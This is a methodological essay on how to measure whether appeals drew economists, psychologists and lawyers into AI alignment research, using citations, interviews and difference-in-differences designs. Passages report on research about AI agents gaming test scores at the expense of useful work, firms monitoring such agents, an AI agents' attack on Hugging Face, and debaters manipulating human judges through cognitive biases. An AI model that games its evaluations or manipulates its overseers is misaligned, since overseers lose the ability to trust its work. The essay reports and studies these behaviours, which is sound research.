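Market prices partly restrain the agent. When AI does less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. The risk of disaster weakens this restraint. With a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys half of output, *m* is 0.95, so the agent values profit 5% less but values its test score as much as before. This makes diversion more attractive, which raises the risk further. The economy can end up with little diversion or a lot, depending on what the agents expect. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter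 values, and their central estimates implied relatively little diversion.

Pinter's introduction cites recent incidents as motivation, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It mentions none of the appeals. The first version is dated October 2026, about three months after both the attack and the economists' statement, so the date alone doesn't show which of them mattered. The stated motive and the subject both suggest it was the attack.

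Pinter and *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* also cite five other economic theory papers on misaligned AI, by Ely and Szentes, by Fudenberg and Liang, by Chassang, by Dworczak and Smolin, and by Bergemann and colleagues. With Pinter's own paper, that makes six since ChatGPT. Three appeared in the five years from Gans's first version to ChatGPT, by Gans, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, and by Korinek and Balwit. If the rate had stayed the same, the later period would still come out at least this far ahead about one time in six. The list is far from complete, and it probably exaggerates the rise, because authors tend to cite recent work.

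Seven of those nine papers came after van Merwijk's appeal, and at least four came after UK AISI's. But almost any text from 2018 would precede most of the later work, and six of the nine also came after ChatGPT. The timing is therefore as consistent with the appeals having had no effect on economists as with their having had one.

The papers are also hard to date. The guide for economists cites Ely and Szentes's paper as 2023, but Pinter cites it as 2025. If it came out in 2023, it may predate Siegmann's agenda of August that year, but if it came out in 2025, it followed both Siegmann's and Korinek's appeals. Only the date of the first public version can settle the order.

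A count by department would also miss some economists' work. Becker observes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI are former academic economists, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organise the July statement.

### Whether professional norms kept economists away

An appeal might fail because its readers aren't in a position to act on it. Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, argue that something like this happened with longtermist research, which concerns effects on the very distant future and includes catastrophic risk from AI. They observe that effective altruist organisations had long recommended a doctorate in economics to people who wanted to do such research, and that many economists were enthusiastic about it, but the profession still produced very little of it.

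Noy and Noy blame a strong preference for "hard" methods, especially mathematical models and statistical estimates of cause and effect. Five leading journals heavily influence who gets tenure, and economists gain little from publishing anywhere else. Theorists are expected to find mechanisms that apply very generally. Empirical economists usually need large datasets and a clean way to isolate a cause, and nobody can estimate the effect of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. This fits the career worries economists described to van Merwijk in 2018. On this account, a weak response to the early appeals is little evidence of whether economists found them convincing.

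But I expect such norms to hold back some kinds of alignment work much more than others. Joint experiments with computer scientists would conflict with nearly all of them, but a mathematical model of an AI system's incentives is ordinary economic theory. Gans wrote one in 2017 and Pinter another in 2026. Noy and Noy's argument therefore explains the lack of interdisciplinary alignment work better than it explains why theorists wrote so little between 2018 and 2022.

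The norms also can't explain why anything changed afterwards. Noy and Noy date them back 30 to 50 years, and economists didn't drop them when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The guide for economists still warns in 2026 that models of extreme outcomes may be difficult to publish. Becker urges economists to accept that colleagues may think them cranks, and says he knows tenured professors at top departments who agree with him in private. ChatGPT and what followed probably made AI a respectable subject, while the preference for hard methods remained. In that case, some economists could have read an appeal in 2018, waited until the subject was safe and published in 2024. A timing test that allowed a lag of one or two years would attribute their papers to ChatGPT rather than to the appeal.

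### An effect on content without an effect on volume

An appeal could also have shifted some of economists' existing AI projects towards alignment without adding any papers. Even the strongest evidence that economists were already turning to AI couldn't rule this out.

The resemblance between the appeals and the later papers is weak evidence that the appeals had an effect. Many of the recent papers are the kind van Merwijk had in mind, publishable in economics journals and with little computer science. But economists who had never heard of van Merwijk would have chosen the same kind of problem, because their profession rewards such papers.

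A more specific match would be more convincing. One of UK AISI's questions starts from a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed in 2015 that when an employer doesn't know what actions a worker could take, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The result assumes that no action can do the employer severe harm, which may be false of an AI system. UK AISI asks what the best arrangement is when that assumption fails and the employer must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the system's usefulness. If economists who had not worked on AI before began to publish extensions of Carroll's result that made exactly this change, UK AISI's list would be a plausible cause, especially if their earlier drafts had been about ordinary workers.

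Looser matches can easily mislead. One question in the guide for economists is how closely firms should monitor their AI systems and what kind of market would encourage them to pay for the monitoring. Pinter studies a similar problem and finds that when all firms spend more on checking their AI agents, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and part of the benefit disappears. This similarity doesn't show that the guide influenced Pinter. The guide labels its question as AI-generated, and if a language model could come up with it, so could an economist who had never read the guide.

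## Reading the citations to an appeal

A paper can take up exactly the question an appeal raised even if its authors never read the appeal, but if they cite it, they had at least heard of it. Citations are also public and fairly easy to date, so a researcher can collect every paper that cites an appeal and check whether anyone in the discipline it addressed wrote any of them.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped to spark "both conversation and collaboration". Citations measure conversation fairly directly, but they are a poor measure of collaboration and a worse one of how many studies exist because of the paper's appeal.

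### Collecting and sorting the citations

The researcher begins by listing every paper that cites the appeal. The 2019 call has a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, which can be used to look up citing papers in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, a similar free database. Some citations are still easy to miss. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a work of theoretical computer science, lists the call as "Why Safety Needs Social Scientists". A search for the exact title would not find this citation, so the researcher should also search for the call's web address.

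These databases are built around papers, so they miss most discussion on forums, including comments from the kind of reader Irving and Askell presumably wanted. One self-described social scientist, commenting on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, had thought about the call carefully enough to object that its "judicial model" of AI ethics would apply to few real cases.

Each citing paper then needs a date, preferably that of its first public version. Riedel and Deibel, who released a database of AI safety papers in December 2020, collected citation totals from Google Scholar but could not see when each citation was made. Such totals can't separate citations made before ChatGPT from those made after it. Riedel and Deibel dated each paper by its preprint until a journal or conference published it, then switched to the publication date. Dating citing papers this way could move a citation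 from 2022 to 2023 and make it look like part of the response to ChatGPT.

The next step is to identify each citing author's discipline, ideally from their doctoral training. For a call addressed to social scientists, the share of citations from social scientists matters more than the total. A hundred citations from computer scientists would show that the call was well known among people it was not meant to recruit.

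The slowest step is reading the sentence that contains each citation. Some authors cite an appeal to explain why they did their study, while others cite it to support a general point, such as that human judgment is fallible. A reader can distinguish the two by deleting the sentence and checking whether the paper still gives the same reason for the study. Two people should sort the sentences independently, without seeing the dates, because someone who expects the call to have mattered before ChatGPT may be more inclined to count early citations as evidence that it did.

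### A few texts from before and after ChatGPT

Yearly counts of citations to the 2019 call were not available from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, nor was the share that came from social scientists. The remaining evidence is a handful of texts, which can illustrate different kinds of citation but can't show how common each kind is.

Sloane and Moss cited the call in their own appeal later in 2019. Irving and Askell hoped for this kind of conversation, but it adds a citation and no alignment work.

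Papers on the early experiments with human judges credit the call less than their subject might suggest. In the abstract of their April 2022 study, Parrish and colleagues cited the 2018 paper that introduced debate, not the 2019 call, and described their work as an initial step in training models to explain their answers. The question for their second experiment, six months later, came from the first.

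*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, which appeared after ChatGPT, cites the call. It analyses the computational difficulty of alignment, which is very different from the experiments on people that Irving and Askell wanted. A citation count would still give it the same weight as a psychology experiment designed in response to the call.

The best example of such an experiment is Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Some rewritten speeches were longer or full of jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some used anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. Each of the 369 participants judged one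 debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The effect is probably larger than it would be for manipulations chosen at random, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models in the intended direction and moved none the other way. They also couldn't establish an effect for any of the four weaknesses separately. Still, the experiment tests Irving and Askell's worry that a debater might win by exploiting the judge's biases.

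Liu and colleagues cite the call twice. The first citation supports the general point that models may learn to exploit features of an argument unrelated to its correctness. The second gives a reason for the study, which they say "builds on calls to test human judgment" in debates. A database that lists only which papers cite which others would record the two citations as one.

Even the second citation doesn't show that the study depended on the call. Liu and colleagues chose the four weaknesses from reviews of human and machine judgment. They left out confirmation bias, which Irving and Askell had used as an example, because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. They also used language models to write the debates, which nobody could have done in 2019. By the time the study appeared, more than seven and a half years after the call, several other teams had published experiments on human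 judges, any of which could have suggested the same question.

### Why the share of citing papers is not the causal share

Authors cite for many reasons. *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (Sjögårde and Didegah, 2021) describes a long-running disagreement over whether citations reflect the quality of the cited work or depend heavily on other things, such as the journal it appeared in. An author who needs a reference for the claim that AI safety involves human psychology might add "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" after finishing the study, because its title fits the claim.

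Citation totals are weak evidence of how much alignment work an appeal caused. Suppose that after an appeal, members of a discipline publish 200 alignment papers. Twelve of them (6%) cite the appeal, and three of those twelve (1.5% of the total) take their research question from it. The causal share is the proportion of the 200 papers that, without the appeal, would not have existed or would have been about something other than alignment. The table gives two histories that could have produced these citations.

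| Papers | Number | Caused by the appeal in history A | Caused by the appeal in history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the appeal and take their question from it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cite the appeal for a general point | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not cite the appeal | 188 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 0 (0%) | 25 (12.5%) |

In history A, the three papers would have addressed the same question without the appeal, because an earlier technical paper had already raised it, and the other nine papers mention the appeal only in passing. In history B, the three papers depended on the appeal. Two of the other nine came from people who entered the field because of it but later chose their own questions. Another 20 papers came from people it influenced indirectly, who had no reason to cite it.

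So the causal share could be above 6% or below 1.5%. The 1.5% figure is based on only three papers, and it drops to 1% if the two readers disagree about one of them.

### Influence that leaves no citation

The 20 papers in history B could have come about in several ways, including hiring and personal contact. A psychologist whom OpenAI hired to run experiments on human judges would probably cite earlier experiments, not the text that led the company to advertise the job. OpenAI also reported, on its page about *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that its researchers were continuing to meet regularly with people from the Stanford workshop to discuss social science and alignment. Someone could have picked up a research question at one of those meetings without needing to cite the published call.

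Supervisors can have the same effect. Suppose a professor reads an appeal and starts a project on how people judge AI systems. A doctoral student who joins the project two years later will read and cite the professor's papers rather than the appeal.

A call can also influence work indirectly, through a later paper. For example, whatever prompted the first of the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues also helped bring about the second. If the call had prompted an experiment in 2020 that other teams followed up, many of those teams might have cited only the experiment.

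A researcher could try to recover these cases by also collecting the papers that cite the citing papers, but this brings in too many. If 50 papers cited an appeal and each was cited 30 times, the second list could contain up to 1,500 papers, most of which might have nothing to do with the appeal.

An abstract can hint at indirect influence without establishing it. The only citation in the abstract of *The cognitive science of AI alignment* is to the UK AI Security Institute, Irving's current employer. Irving's work may have influenced the paper through the institute, or the paper may cite the institute only as a source on AI's abilities.

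### Citations rise when a topic takes off

Even an accurate yearly count of citations could make an appeal look more influential than it was, because a growing topic produces more papers that could cite it. If the same percentage of the safety papers in Silva's count had cited the 2019 call each year, its citations from those conferences would have risen about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, without the call becoming any more important to the people citing it.

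Sjögårde and Didegah tested whether papers in growing topics receive more citations. They counted citations up to March 2021 for papers published in 2015 in eight disciplines. They measured each topic's growth by dividing its average yearly output in 2016–2018 by its average in 2013–2015. They adjusted for the journal's impact factor (a measure of how often its articles are cited), the number of authors and the number of references.

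Papers in faster-growing topics had a citation advantage in all eight disciplines. An increase of one in the growth ratio tripled the odds that a psychology paper would receive more than three citations, and multiplied the odds by 1.68 in a group covering political science and economics. Tripling the odds does not triple the probability, although Sjögårde and Didegah describe the psychology result as three times more likely. A psychology paper with a 50% chance of passing three citations in a topic of constant size would have a 75% chance in a topic that doubled. In the political science and economics group, the chance would rise from 50% to 63%.

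These figures can't give a correction for the 2019 call, because psychology's average growth ratio was only 1.1, while the call's topic grew many times over. The analysis also didn't adjust for the authors' prestige. Irving and Askell wrote the call at OpenAI, which ChatGPT later made famous, and that affiliation alone might have attracted some citations.

A simple partial remedy is to divide the citations by the number of papers on the topic. In another invented example, 5 of 100 papers on how people judge AI cite an appeal in 2021, and 40 of 1,000 do so in 2025. Citations rise eightfold, but the share of papers citing the appeal falls from 5% to 4%.

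Dividing this way can also hide a real effect, because a publication sometimes causes its topic to grow. Sjögårde and Didegah mention the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record. Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005, and his proposal led to a rapid increase in papers about it. If an appeal made its topic grow in the same way, the share of papers citing it might stay flat even though its influence was very large. The 2019 call probably didn't have an effect on that scale, since so few experiments of the kind it described appeared before ChatGPT.

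### How an appeal could reach another field

An appeal can't affect people who never come across it. Roytburg and Miller provide some evidence on how easily ideas might spread between neighbouring fields. They mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of the links stayed within one field. Random pairing would give roughly 50% for two groups of about these sizes.

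The divide looks smaller when each field is measured separately. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links within safety, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs within ethics. The overall figure, 83.1%, is higher than both because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the figures for both fields. These three percentages are consistent with a calculation that places every author in one of two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network had published work that used keywords from both fields. Such people could pass an appeal from one field to the other, and there may be more of them than a reader would expect from the overall figure.

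Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most links appeared on 58.0% of those chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still appeared on 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors who link all kinds of researchers, rather than from specialists who link these two fields.

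If psychology and AI safety are connected in a similar way, an appeal's success could depend on whether a few people pass it on. The citations would then come in clusters. Twelve citing papers from one laboratory and its former students would be closer to one response than to twelve, so an analyst should count independent groups as well as papers. Checking how many co-authors separate each citing psychologist from Irving or Askell would also help. If nearly all the citing psychologists had already worked with one of them or with one of their collaborators, personal contact would be a more likely explanation for the citations than the published text.

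The comparison has limits. People can be influenced by a paper without knowing anyone who worked on it, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture this. They also removed authors with only one paper in the collection, who made up 78% of the total. Newcomers recruited by an appeal would often be in that group. And ethics researchers at AI conferences are already much closer to AI safety than most psychologists are.

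### Checking the citations against other evidence

Interviews can reveal what citations leave out, and *Studying People to Study AI* is a partial model. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about why they did or didn't do research with human participants. The most prominent obstacles for the researchers they studied were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value research on people less and to collaborate across disciplines less often. A psychologist persuaded by an appeal might therefore have trouble finding a technical partner, and a citation count would not show that the appeal had persuaded them.

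Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so nearly everyone they spoke to was already in the field. They also note that people who agreed to an interview were probably already engaged with research on people. A study of the 2019 call would need to include both psychologists who responded to it and psychologists who read it and carried on with their previous work. Attendees of the Stanford workshop would be a good first group to study, because they are known to have encountered the ideas, whatever they later cited.

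In these interviews, it would be better to ask how the project began before mentioning the call. If the interviewer starts by asking whether the call influenced the project, some authors will politely agree, and others may prefer to think that the idea was their own. The interviewer could then ask what the author would otherwise have worked on, since someone who gave up a study of chatbots would have been researching AI anyway and changed only the topic.

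Memories of a decision made years ago are unreliable, so it helps to have documents from the time. Liu and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans. If such a plan refers to the call, the researchers can't have added the reference while writing up the results. A grant application or an early email would be better still, since researchers often register a plan only after they have settled on a question.

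Acknowledgements can show contact that the reference list leaves out. An author who thanks Irving for suggesting an experiment may have got the idea in conversation, even if the paper doesn't cite the call. But this evidence is ambiguous, because people also thank colleagues who commented on a finished draft.

Career histories help to separate people the call recruited from those already working on alignment. If a psychologist published on alignment in 2017, the 2019 call can't have brought them into the subject, though it may have changed what they did next. There would be much stronger evidence of recruitment if a psychologist who had never written about AI read the call in 2019 and began a debate experiment the next year. The evidence would be stronger still if they could name the project they had dropped to make time for the experiment.

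## Comparing disciplines that received an appeal with disciplines that did not

Citations and interviews can connect an appeal to particular papers, but they can't show how many alignment papers a discipline would have published without the appeal. A comparison with a discipline that received no appeal can help researchers estimate that number, since ChatGPT and other events of the same years affected both disciplines.

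### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design for research without a randomised experiment. The researcher measures how much alignment work changed in a discipline that received an appeal, then subtracts the change in a comparison discipline over the same period:

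estimated effect = (after − before, with an appeal) − (after − before, without one)

Measuring each discipline against its own past removes lasting differences between disciplines, such as size. Subtracting the change in a discipline that received no appeal from the change in one that did removes events that affected both equally. The result is the effect of the appeal only if both disciplines would have changed by the same amount without it. This is the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe how the discipline that received the appeal would have changed without it.

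The assumption fails in the earlier invented example, where the economists would have gained 30 papers without the appeal but the comparison discipline gained only 2. The estimated effect of the appeal therefore includes 28 papers that would have been written anyway.

The method also assumes that an event has no effect before it happens, which *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) states as part of the standard model. The 2019 call may have violated this assumption, because its ideas were already reaching social scientists in 2018. Any papers that resulted that year would raise the "before" count and make the call look less effective. Ending the "before" period in 2017 would avoid the problem but lose a year of data.

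### Education, business and the humanities as comparisons

Duede and colleagues found AI engagement rising in all 20 fields they studied, so there may be no discipline that AI hasn't affected, but the comparison doesn't require one. The comparison discipline needs to have been moving toward AI at a similar pace to the discipline that received the appeal, and its members need to have had some reason to work on alignment. Few of them should have heard about the appeal. These requirements conflict, since the disciplines most like psychology are also the ones where people were most likely to come across a call to psychologists.

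Education, business, and arts and humanities are natural candidates for comparison because no appeal named them. Education is probably the best match for psychology. Its researchers run experiments on people and study how people learn to reason, which is close to what Irving and Askell wanted. After 2022, however, education researchers had their own urgent problem with chatbots, which students were using to write essays. Education is therefore a reasonable comparison for the years between the 2019 call and ChatGPT, but a much weaker one afterwards.

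Business is a better match for economics. Business researchers study incentives inside firms, so they could take up many of the same alignment questions, and Castro-Torres and colleagues found more AI adoption there than in any other social science. But business schools employ many economists, who may read the same appeals as their colleagues in economics departments. Suppose an appeal to economists adds 8 alignment papers per 10,000 in economics and 3 per 10,000 in business. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of 5 instead of 8, because it subtracts the increase in business. Sorting authors by doctoral training would count the economists in business schools as economists, but it wouldn't remove the appeal's effect on a marketing professor who heard about it from one of them.

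Arts and humanities is too mixed to use as a single comparison. Philosophers were writing about the control of AI before any of these appeals, while historians and literary scholars have had little reason to. A discipline that would produce almost no alignment work with or without an appeal can't show how such work would have changed in other disciplines without one. Dentistry is a poor comparison for the same reason. AI adoption there grew 23-fold between 2005 and 2024, according to Castro-Torres and colleagues, and no appeal was addressed to dentists, but few dentists would have worked on alignment in any case. Philosophy on its own might be a useful comparison for law or political theory.

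The 2019 call covered so many fields that it is harder to find disciplines that received no appeal. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell wrote that "many fields of social science are applicable" and listed seven fields only as examples. Later that year, Sloane and Moss asked for full use of the social sciences, including the qualitative ones. Read literally, the two texts cover nearly every social science, and education and business are only partial exceptions.

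Disciplines can also be compared by how directly an appeal addressed them. Irving and Askell described in detail experiments for people who study human judgment, mentioned political science by name, and did not mention education. If the call had an effect, alignment work should have risen most in experimental psychology, less in political science and least in education. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could produce the same order, since experimental psychologists have the most tests they can give to a chatbot, so the comparison would be much stronger evidence for papers from before that date.

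### A model from research on prizes

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied a similar problem on a far larger scale. They asked whether a scientific topic grows unusually fast after someone wins a prize for work on it. Prize committees may favour topics that are already growing, just as people who write appeals may favour disciplines that are already turning to AI.

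They collected 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each one to five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize. They compared growth on six measures, including the numbers of papers, citations and scientists publishing on the topic for the first time.

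The prizewinning topics pulled ahead in the year after the prize. Ten years later they were producing 39.8% more papers than the matched topics and attracting 36.7% more new entrants. Nearly half of the entrants were publishing their first paper. If appeals work similarly, many of the people they recruit will be doctoral students.

Matching makes parallel trends more believable but doesn't guarantee them, because a committee of experts might see that a topic is about to grow quickly before its paper counts change. Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. Uzzi was less cautious in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, saying that prizes, rather than money, drive science. The matched comparison is consistent with Uzzi's claim but can't establish it.

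Growth also varied a lot between topics. Although prizes raised growth on average, only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew more than their own five matches. So even if appeals generally worked, a study of a single appeal could easily find that the discipline that received it fell behind its matches.

Like a prize, an appeal is a dated public statement that a topic deserves attention, and it can reach people who weren't looking for a new subject. Uzzi told Physics World that a prize makes scientists more aware of a topic and creates "the perception that it is a growth area". An appeal could have the same effects.

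The differences mostly suggest that an appeal would have a smaller effect than a prize. A prize honours existing work, so newcomers have methods to copy and senior people to join, whereas most of the appeals asked for work that hardly existed. Prizes also tend to come from within a discipline. In the study, 78% of them went almost entirely to people from one discipline, and topics with these prizes grew more than topics with general prizes. Alignment researchers wrote most of the appeals, and an economist deciding what will impress a hiring committee has little reason to defer to them. A 40% increase is therefore better treated as an optimistic guess at an appeal's effect than as a forecast.

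A researcher could copy the design more closely by matching topics within one discipline. For example, psychologists' papers on how people judge arguments from AI systems could be compared with papers on five other topics in psychology that had grown at the same rate before 2019. All six topics would share the same journals and job market. But the topic that Irving and Askell asked about was so small in 2018 that it has almost no growth history to distinguish it from thousands of other small topics.

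### When the answer depends on the scale

Even with a good comparison discipline, the result can depend on how the researcher measures change. For example, alignment papers might rise from 1 to 4 per thousand papers in a discipline that received an appeal, and from 0.5 to 2 per thousand in one that did not. The increases are 3 and 1.5, so the appeal seems to have added 1.5 papers per thousand in absolute terms. But both shares grew fourfold, so the appeal seems to have had no effect in proportional terms.

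Each answer depends on a different guess about what would have happened without the appeal. The absolute comparison assumes that the first discipline would have gained 1.5 papers per thousand, like the second, and reached 2.5. The proportional comparison assumes that it would have quadrupled to 4. Both guesses can be right only if the disciplines started from the same share or if neither would have changed. The prize study has an advantage here because its matched topics started at about the same size as the prizewinning ones.

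Roth and Sant'Anna prove a more general version of this result. Parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only when treatment was assigned at random, when the outcome would have stayed stable without treatment, or when the population is a mixture of those two cases. The appeals did not go to disciplines chosen at random, and those disciplines' interest in AI was far from stable. A researcher therefore has to justify the choice of scale.

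Some choices lead to impossible results, which can help to rule them out. Roth and Sant'Anna tested the effects of minimum wage increases between 2007 and 2015. Applying the assumption to every wage level implied that, without the increases, a negative number of people would have earned between about $5 and $7 an hour in the states that raised their minimum. Similarly, if alignment work in the comparison discipline had fallen from 2 papers per thousand to 0.5, the absolute comparison would predict −0.5 papers per thousand for a discipline that started at 1.

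The proportional scale is the better default here because AI's share of most disciplines has tended to grow by a percentage of itself each year. On that scale, the invented appeal had no visible effect. But when the starting number is small, a difference of a few papers can greatly alter the proportional change. If the comparison discipline published 10,000 papers in each period, its alignment papers rose from 5 to 20. If it had happened to publish 7 at the start, they would have grown 2.9-fold, and the appeal would appear to have raised alignment work by 40%.

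### Adding the rest of AI research

A third comparison can show whether alignment work grew faster than a discipline's other work on AI. Suppose the total number of AI papers tripled in the discipline that received the appeal and grew sixfold in the one that did not. The starting levels in the table are also invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discipline with an appeal** | | | |
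| Alignment papers per thousand | 1 | 4 | fourfold |
| AI papers per thousand | 20 | 60 | threefold |
| Alignment as a share of AI papers | 5% | 6.7% | up by a third |
| **Discipline without an appeal** | | | |
| Alignment papers per thousand | 0.5 | 2 | fourfold |
| AI papers per thousand | 10 | 60 | sixfold |
| Alignment as a share of AI papers | 5% | 3.3% | down by a third |

AI research grew twice as much in the comparison discipline as in the discipline that received the appeal, but alignment work grew no faster there. Alignment's share of AI research fell by a third in the comparison discipline. If it had fallen as much in the discipline that received the appeal, its members would have published 2 alignment papers per thousand in the later period. They published 4, so the appeal now seems to have doubled their alignment work.

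This method is called triple difference. Comparing only alignment papers gives a biased result whenever AI research grew faster in one discipline than in the other. Comparing all AI papers estimates that bias, so the researcher can remove it. *The Triple Difference Estimator* (Olden and Møen, 2022) shows that both comparisons can be biased, as long as the bias is the same in both. The method therefore needs only one parallel trends assumption, which here is that alignment's share of AI research would have changed by the same proportion in both disciplines without the appeal.

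That may be no easier to believe than the original assumption. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that the estimate may remain biased if the two comparisons are biased for different reasons. Suppose the comparison discipline is education, and half of its 60 AI papers per thousand in the later period are about students who cheat with chatbots. Those papers have no bearing on how much alignment work to expect in psychology. Without them, AI papers in education would have tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand, alignment's share would have risen from 5% to 6.7%, and the apparent effect of the appeal would be zero. Alignment work grew fourfold in both disciplines either way, so the whole estimate depends on which other AI papers the researcher counts.

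Triple difference works best when an appeal changes what researchers study within AI, because alignment's share of AI papers then rises while the total number of AI papers stays the same. If the appeal also draws people into other kinds of AI research, those papers are counted as part of the background trend, and the method underestimates the appeal's effect.

### Unequal exposure to language models

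ChatGPT affected some disciplines more than others. A psychologist could give it a standard reasoning test the day it came out, while an archaeologist had fewer obvious uses for it. For this reason alone, two disciplines with parallel trends in alignment work before November 2022 may have diverged afterwards, and matching them carefully on the earlier years would not prevent this.

Differences in exposure to AI are easier to account for when the appeal came later. UK AISI published its questions for economists nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, so a researcher could choose comparison disciplines where publishing on AI had changed after ChatGPT in the same way as in economics. Matching disciplines on their AI papers from 2023 and 2024 would account for part of the difference in exposure. Later models could still affect the disciplines differently, for example if AI systems became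 good at economic theory before fieldwork.

For the 2019 call, stopping the comparison at the end of 2022 is safest, though it will miss slow responses.

### Why ten people would not show up

Suppose psychology and the comparison discipline would each publish 40 alignment papers a year without an appeal. An appeal then persuades ten psychologists to move into alignment, and each publishes one alignment paper a year. Over four years, the appeal adds 40 papers to the 160 that psychologists would have published anyway.

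A standard test would probably miss the effect of an appeal that added 40 papers, a 25% increase. If papers appear independently of one another, chance alone makes the difference-in-differences vary by about 25 papers in either direction, so an analyst would need to see roughly 50 extra papers to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. A true increase of 40 would reach that threshold only about one time in three.

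In practice the chance of detecting an effect is lower, because each discipline's output also varies for reasons specific to it, such as a new journal or one large laboratory. Suppose these raise or lower each discipline's four-year total by about 20%, or 32 papers. The appeal would then have to recruit about 25 people for the analyst to have a 50% chance of detecting its effect. Averaging over many comparison disciplines would reduce that number to about 18, but not much further, because psychology's own variation would remain.

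Ten people is still a lot for a single article to bring in. Gates guessed that AI organisations opened at most two suitable jobs a year for social scientists, so ten new researchers would have been several years of hiring. An appeal takes little effort to write and could be well worth writing even if its effect is too small for any comparison of disciplines to detect.

### False dates and false recipients

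Placebo tests check whether a method finds effects where there can't be any. In the simplest kind, a researcher uses a false date, such as pretending that the 2019 call appeared in early 2016, and repeats the analysis with papers published up to the end of 2017. If psychologists still seem to have responded, the trends in psychology and its comparison discipline were already diverging before the real call. This is a real risk because AI began to spread faster through the social sciences at about that time.

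In a test with false recipients, the researcher keeps the true date of the call but treats another discipline as its recipient. The researcher repeats the analysis for education, business, philosophy and so on, then checks where psychology, the actual recipient, ranks among the estimates. If the call had a large effect, psychology should rank first. With only four comparison disciplines, though, it would rank first by luck one time in five. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 comparison disciplines, and it would be hard to find that many that produce any alignment work but have not received an appeal.

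Jin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their matched topics and found no unusual growth after the year the other topic won its prize. They had more than 11,000 prizewinning topics. For an appeal, it might be more practical to test a topic the appeal did not mention than a discipline it did not address. A researcher could count psychologists' papers on whether patients trust medical robots, a topic Irving and Askell did not ask them to study. If the number of those papers rose as much as the number of alignment papers, the call would be a poor explanation for either increase.

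A failed placebo test is more informative than a passed one, because with a handful of papers a year, two disciplines could be drifting apart quite fast without the drift being statistically significant. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews methods that allow for some drift instead of assuming there is none. In the invented example, the absolute difference was 1.5 papers per thousand. If the gap between the disciplines had already been widening by 0.2 a year before the appeal, another four years at that rate would explain 0.8 of the 1.5. The remaining 0.7 might be due to the appeal, if the drift did not speed up.

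### Fixing a test in advance for legal alignment

A researcher who can choose the comparison discipline, the scale and the dates after seeing the data can usually find a combination that gives the expected answer. For recent appeals, researchers can still make these choices before seeing the data. The best candidate is the January 2026 paper on legal alignment, because most responses to it from legal scholars have probably not come out yet.

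The paper by Kolt and colleagues is best described as a research agenda for both law and computer science, with a fairly gentle invitation to lawyers. They write that their questions need expertise from "law, computer science, and other disciplines", and they close by looking forward to collaboration. But they say that their sections on testing and improving AI systems are mainly for technical researchers, and that only the part on institutions is mainly for researchers in law and governance. They also include a glossary for readers without legal training. A researcher testing the paper's effect on law should therefore expect a smaller response than a direct appeal might get, and can't use computer science as a comparison discipline.

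The 2019 call had already named law, so the test can estimate only what the 2026 paper added. Political science is a useful comparison because the 2019 call named it too and no later appeal singled it out. Political scientists also study AI regulation, so new AI laws should affect both disciplines.

The table gives one possible plan. A researcher would post it publicly before counting any papers from 2026 onwards.

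| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2021–2025 | Includes the legal alignment work that came before the paper |
| Test period | 2027–2029 | Most papers from 2026 were probably under way before anyone could read the agenda |
| Date of each paper | First public draft | Law journals can take a year or more to publish an article |
| Authors who count | Anyone with a law degree, except the agenda's 17 authors | Many legal scholars have no doctorate, and the agenda's authors were already in the field |
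| Papers that count | Those on designing AI systems to follow legal rules or use legal methods | This is the agenda's own definition |
| Comparison | Political science, then sociology and philosophy | Chosen before anyone sees the later counts |
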